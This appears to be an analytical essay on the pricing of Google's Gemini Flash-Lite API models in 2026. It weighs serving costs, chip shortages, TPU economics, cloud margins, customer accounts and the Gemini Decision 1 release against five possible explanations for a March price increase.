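Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, gave the 78% figure in Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) and credited "model optimizations, efficiency and utilization improvements". Better utilization can't reduce costs further once the chips are fully used.

Pichai didn't say which models the average covered or what the unit was, which could be a token or a whole response. An average can also fall without any model getting cheaper. For example, if a million tokens cost $4.00 to serve on a large model and $0.40 on a small one, raising the small model's share of traffic from half to nine tenths cuts the average from $2.20 to $0.76, or by 65%. Pichai credited technical improvements rather than a shift like this, but the saving on Flash-Lite could still be much larger or smaller than 78%.

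The cost of AI responses in Google Search kept falling. In April, Pichai reported in Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) that the core AI responses in Search cost over 30% less than when Google moved them to Gemini 3. In July, he said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) that responses in AI Mode, the chatbot-like part of Search, cost less than at any time since its launch. Both statements are about Google's own product, where Google can shorten the answers or choose a smaller model, while API customers make those choices themselves.

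The table shows the five quarters around the launch. API traffic is the number of tokens Google's own models process for customers who use them directly through the API, and free cash flow is the cash left from operations after capital spending. The first traffic figure comes from Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* and the last from Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). Two of the cloud revenue figures come from PYMNTS's *Pichai Says Gemini App Has 650 Million Downloads* and Haranas's *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise* (2026). Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026) lists capital spending for every quarter.

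| Quarter | API tokens per minute | Cloud revenue ($ billion) | Capital spending ($ billion) | Free cash flow ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 7 billion | 15.2 | 24.0 | 24.5 |
| Q4 2025 | over 10 billion | 17.7 | 27.9 | 24.6 |
| Q1 2026 | over 16 billion | 20.0 | 35.7 | 10.1 |
| Q2 2026 | about 22 billion | 24.8 | 44.9 | −5.9 |
| Q3 2026 | nearly 32 billion | 30.7 | 51.4 | −9.1 |

API traffic more than quadrupled in a year. It grew by about 60% between the February and April calls, when 3.1 Flash-Lite came out, but Alphabet doesn't say how much of the growth came from Flash-Lite. Use of larger models also grew quickly. Alphabet said on the February call that Gemini 3 Pro had been processing three times as many tokens a day as 2.5 Pro. Reasoning and agents also increase token counts even when the number of customers stays the same.

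A small number of very large customers probably account for much of the traffic. In April, Pichai said 330 Google Cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in 12 months, and by July there were nearly 500. At posted prices, a trillion tokens with the example request's mix of input and output cost about $413,000 with 3.1 Flash-Lite and $139,000 with 2.5 Flash-Lite. Of the 330 customers in April, 35 had passed ten trillion tokens, a volume that would cost each of them at least $2.7 million a year more with 3.1 Flash-Lite.

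Google did not have enough computing capacity to meet demand. In February, Pichai said that capacity was the biggest worry for Alphabet's management and that he expected the shortage to last throughout 2026. In April, he said cloud revenue would have been higher if Google had been able to meet demand. In July, he said Google was still "supply constrained". By then, the cloud business had a backlog of $514 billion in signed contracts, some of them for hardware.

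Alphabet responded by spending more. In February, it planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026. By October, it expected to spend about $200 billion that year, rising to $300 billion in 2027, according to Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. Capital spending in the third quarter exceeded the cash from Alphabet's operations by 21%, and the company sold shares and borrowed to cover the gap. But new spending takes time to relieve a shortage. Pichai told investors in February that capacity in 2026 depended on Alphabet's spending in earlier years.

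### How Google's own chips may lower its costs

Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), which are built for the large matrix multiplications that make up most of a language model's computation. It also buys chips from Nvidia. With TPUs, Google pays for manufacturing but not for Nvidia's profit margin. It can also design the chips, data centers and models to suit one another.

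In April, Google introduced separate chips for training and for serving. Pichai said that the serving chip, TPU 8i, delivers 80% better performance per dollar than the previous generation. At that ratio, the same work costs 44% less (1 − 1/1.8). Pichai didn't say whether the dollars were Google's costs or the prices its customers pay to rent the chips. The new chip could have affected the cost of serving Flash-Lite at its launch in March only if Google was already using it.

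Sharing chips between businesses can also lower Google's serving costs. Google trains models, answers searches and serves cloud customers with the same kinds of hardware, so it can use spare capacity from one job for another. The half-price Batch and Flex services let Google run some customer requests on spare capacity. Pichai also said that selling TPU systems to outside customers gives Google economies of scale.

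But those sales give Google another use for its chips, which makes each one more valuable. Suppose a chip costs Google $1.00 an hour to run, brings in $2.00 by serving Flash-Lite requests, and could be rented to another customer for $3.00. Flash-Lite is profitable by ordinary accounting, but Google earns $1.00 an hour less than it would by renting out the chip. When chips are scarce, the rent Google could earn matters more to its decision than the running cost, so its low production costs may not lead to low prices.

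Google considers more than what customers will pay when it allocates chips. Pichai said in April that Google starts with what its research division needs to train new models, then plans for Search, YouTube and cloud customers. In February, chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi expected just over half of Alphabet's machine-learning capacity in 2026 to go to the cloud business, which sells many things besides Gemini.

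### Why the cloud margin doesn't reveal Flash-Lite's

Google Cloud's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, rose from about 24% in the third quarter of 2025 to 36.2% a year later. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts operating income for the latest quarter at $11.12 billion, three times as much as a year earlier. These figures cover all of Google Cloud, so they don't show that Gemini models are very profitable.

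Flash-Lite is probably too small a part of the business to noticeably affect that margin. At nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, API traffic would total about 4,240 trillion tokens a quarter. If Google had billed all of them at 3.1 Flash-Lite's Standard rates, with the same mix as the example request, it would have earned about $1.75 billion in revenue, or 6% of cloud revenue. If Flash-Lite handled a tenth of the traffic, its revenue would have been about $175 million. Even if Google kept half of that as profit, the cloud margin would be less than 0.3 percentage points higher than if it had only broken even on Flash-Lite.

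The rest of the segment includes rented computing power, databases, office software and the security company Wiz, which Alphabet bought in March. Since the spring, Google has also begun selling whole TPU systems, and Rijo quotes Alphabet calling these sales a "meaningful contributor" to revenue growth in the third quarter. Profit margins on chip sales are unrelated to those on AI services such as translation.

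Accounting rules also spread the cost of a server over its working life, as depreciation. In the third quarter, Alphabet's depreciation of property and equipment was $8.4 billion, less than a sixth of the $51.4 billion it spent on new equipment and buildings. Current margins therefore mostly reflect older, smaller purchases. Ashkenazi has warned repeatedly that depreciation and energy costs will weigh on profits.

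On the April call, Citi analyst Ron Josey asked what was driving cloud margins up and suggested "demand, maybe pricing". Ashkenazi credited revenue growth and efficient operations, including the use of AI to write code, but didn't mention prices. That omission is weak evidence that price increases weren't a major cause, since executives have good reason not to discuss them, and even a tripled Flash-Lite price would have been minor in a $20 billion quarter.

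Ashkenazi also said that Alphabet allocates infrastructure costs between its businesses according to consumption. To calculate a margin for Flash-Lite, Alphabet would also have to divide those costs between models that share the same chips. The result would depend on how much of the training budget it assigned to Flash-Lite and whether it treated overnight Batch requests as nearly free or as costly as any others.

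### The work Google assigns to Flash and Flash-Lite

At launch in March, Google recommended Flash-Lite mainly for bulk tasks such as translation and moderation. By May, Gerstenhaber was also describing it as precise enough for agents, both for calling outside tools and for orchestration (deciding which tool or model should handle each step). In July, Doshi presented 3.5 Flash-Lite as a way to "scale agentic workflows" and 3.6 Flash as the "workhorse" for coding and office work.

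In July, Google advised setting 3.5 Flash-Lite to minimal or low thinking for high-volume tasks and to a higher level for subagent work, in which a main agent delegates parts of a job to other models. In one Google demonstration, 3.6 Flash acts as the "master agent" and 3.5 Flash-Lite generates 25 web designs. If each design takes 3,000 output tokens, the designs cost about 19 cents with Flash-Lite and 56 cents with 3.6 Flash at its undiscounted rate. Writing 2,000 tokens of instructions with 3.6 Flash adds 1.5 cents. Excluding input, the combined system costs about 20 cents, roughly a third as much as using 3.6 Flash for everything. The saving is smaller if 3.6 Flash has to read and correct all 25 designs.

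Subagent work gives Google a reason to improve Flash-Lite in ways that moderation customers may not need. Doshi reports that 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 1,140 on GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, against 642 for 3.1 Flash-Lite. The 3.5 model also outscored the middle-tier 3 Flash on fixing software (54.2% to 49.6%) and operating a computer (74.0% to 65.1%). An agent developer could reasonably pay more for these improvements, but a website that sorts comments into two categories has little use for computer operation.

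Pichai told investors in July that there was "tons of demand" for the Flash series because of its balance of performance and cost. His remark covers both tiers, so it doesn't show which one customers wanted. Google also began rolling out the 3.5 version of Flash-Lite in Search in July, so API customers now share the model, and perhaps the chips that run it, with one of the busiest services on the internet.

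### Customers chosen by Google

When 3.1 Flash-Lite became generally available in May, Google published favorable accounts from several companies. These show that the model can work well for some buyers, but Google could choose which customers to quote, so they don't show how often buyers were dissatisfied.

Gladly, which runs customer service for retailers, gave the most detail. Its agent for text messages, WhatsApp and Instagram uses Flash-Lite at every step, from choosing tools to deciding when to pass a conversation to a person, and makes millions of calls to the model each week. Gladly reports that 95% of full replies arrive within about 1.8 seconds. It also reports a success rate of about 99.6% under heavy load, which probably measures whether requests went through rather than whether the answers were right. That would leave about four failed requests in every thousand, which Google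 Cloud doesn't charge for.

Gerstenhaber reports that Gladly's costs were roughly 60% lower than with "comparable thinking-tier models on the same token mix". Because the token mix was the same, this compares prices and leaves out any difference in how many tokens the models used. The post doesn't name the other models. At posted prices, 3.1 Flash-Lite is 50% cheaper than 3 Flash and 70% to 75% cheaper than Claude Haiku 4.5, so Gladly may have averaged several models. Gladly's costs would have been higher than with 2.5 Flash-Lite on the same token mix.

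Several other customers valued speed. OffDeal, whose software looks up financial data for investment bankers during Zoom calls, found that only Flash-Lite answered quickly enough without losing quality. It also uses the model to sort email by asking several short questions about each message in parallel, then uses the answers to decide which agents to run. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, credited Flash-Lite with making its coding assistant more responsive. The finance platform Ramp said Gemini models were ahead in its own benchmarks on the trade-off between cost, speed and intelligence, but Google's post doesn't include the scores.

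None of these companies says what it paid before and after switching. OffDeal's account suggests why some customers might accept a higher price, since a cheaper model that answers too late is useless in a live call. Companies that process documents overnight don't have that reason to pay more.

### Gemini Decision 1

On 11 November 2026, Google released Gemini Decision 1, a model for some of the simplest work it had recommended for Flash-Lite. According to the release notes copied by Releasebot, the model makes yes-or-no decisions, chooses between categories and scores material against a rubric. It accepts text, images, audio, video and PDFs, and uses no output tokens.

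Google describes the decisions as "calibrated". In a calibrated system, about nine in ten decisions made with 90% confidence are correct. This helps with content moderation because a site can act automatically when the model is confident and send doubtful cases to a person or a larger model. With an ordinary language model, a developer usually has to ask the model to write out a confidence estimate, which uses output tokens and may not be reliable.

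The release note links to a pricing page but gives no rate, unlike Google's notes for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Neon, which both came out within a week. If Google bills only for input, Decision 1 costs less than another model when its input price is below

> other model's input price + other model's output price × (output tokens ÷ input tokens)

For the moderation job, with 500 input tokens and a 20-token verdict, Decision 1's break-even price against 3.1 Flash-Lite is $0.25 + $1.50 × 0.04 = $0.31 per million tokens. If Flash-Lite also wrote 100 thinking tokens per comment, the break-even price would be $0.61. For the labeling job, with 2,000 tokens in and 10 out, the break-even price without thinking tokens is just under $0.26. To be cheaper than 2.5 Flash-Lite without thinking, Decision 1 would have to cost less than about $0.12 per million tokens for moderation and $0.10 for labeling.

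Removing output tokens would save customers only a little on labeling unless Google also charged less for input. The saving would be larger where a general model would otherwise reason before giving a short answer.

### Five explanations of the March price

The March price has at least five plausible explanations, and more than one may be right. They imply different things about how Google would price Flash-Lite as conditions change.

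| Explanation | Rivals cut their prices | Serving gets cheaper | Google gets more chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better model, priced for its value | Price falls | Little change | Little change |
| Higher serving cost | Little change | Price falls | Little change |
| Scarce capacity | Little change while chips are full | Price may fall, as each chip serves more requests | Price falls |
| A ladder of tiers | Little change until the next model | Little change until the next model | Little change until the next model |
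| A low price to win volume | Price falls quickly | Price falls | Price falls |

Google's own statements come closest to the first explanation. Doshi said 3.5 Flash-Lite's price and "significantly better quality" gave it a strong ratio of price to performance. If Google prices by value, it looks at what customers would otherwise pay for similar results. In March, 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini were two obvious alternatives, and 3.1 Flash-Lite cost no more than either for input and less for output. Under this kind of pricing, the later fall in rivals' prices to $0.10/$0.50 should have pushed Flash-Lite's price down, unless its customers think it is better or find it hard to switch.

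Willison wrote in May that the three major labs seemed to be starting to "probe the price tolerance of their API customers". He cited Gemini 3.5 Flash at three times the price of 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at twice the price of GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at about 1.46 times the price of 4.6 after allowing for its tokenizer. He was discussing these more expensive models, not Flash-Lite's price in March, though the same reasoning could apply to it.

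A company testing how much its customers will pay should keep the price increases they accept and reverse those that drive them away. In July, Google charged more for its new Flash-Lite and cut the output price of Flash on the same day. This could mean that Flash-Lite customers had accepted the March price while Flash customers had resisted the May price. It could also mean that 3.6 Flash was cheaper to serve than 3.5 Flash.

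Serving costs could have risen for Flash-Lite while falling across Gemini as a whole, because the new model may need more computation per token. The increase would have to be large to explain the whole price change. If the 78% decline was steady through 2025 and applied equally to every model, half a year of it would have reduced the cost of serving 2.5 Flash-Lite to √0.22 = 47% of its level in July 2025. To keep the same ratio of price to cost with an output price 3.75 times as high, Google would need the new model to cost

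> 3.75 ÷ 0.47 ≈ 8

times as much per output token as the old one did by December. The same calculation for input gives a little over five times. Both models produced about 365 tokens per second in Google's tests, and a model that needs eight times the computation would normally be slower on the same hardware. But Google could have kept up the speed by spreading the new model over more or newer chips, which would also have raised its cost.

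Google still charged the launch price in October, despite further savings in Search and a new serving chip. If cost set the price, it should have fallen as serving got cheaper. Willison also found it interesting that Google put the expensive 3.5 Flash into free consumer products. Google can pay for those with advertising and subscriptions, but it would be less likely to use a model so widely if it were very expensive to run.

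Statements by Alphabet's executives support the capacity explanation more than any other. They described a shortage on every call from February to July, although none of them linked it to API prices. With too few chips, Google has little reason to charge a low price that attracts requests it can't serve. It would also be expected to discount off-peak use and limit new customers, and it introduced Flex in April and closed the 2.5 models to new API customers in September. The explanation fits less well with Google's half-price offer on 3.7 Flash, which began in August and would have attracted more traffic to a larger model. Perhaps the shortage had eased by then, or Google was more worried about losing agent developers to competitors.

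The ladder explanation is based on Google's price list and migration advice rather than on any stated plan. According to this explanation, Google launches each Flash-Lite at the price of an earlier Flash, keeps that price fixed while the model is on sale, and eventually withdraws the cheapest models. Customers already using Flash-Lite have no cheaper tier to move to, so they pay more when they upgrade. The explanation predicts the price of 3.5 Flash-Lite exactly, but the March price was lower than the $0.30/$2.50 it implies.

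That difference is the best argument that Google was trying to win volume. By charging 40% less for output than it did for 2.5 Flash, Google gave customers of its own middle tier and of more expensive rivals a reason to try the new model. Gerstenhaber's claim of "unmatched cost-efficiency" and the growth in API traffic both fit this aim, though neither shows that Google accepted a low margin. If Google had wanted volume above all, it could have kept the old price of $0.10/$0.40, and it would have quickly answered the price cuts at OpenAI and Anthropic. It would also have needed chips to serve the extra requests, and Pichai had already told investors that Google would be short of them all year.
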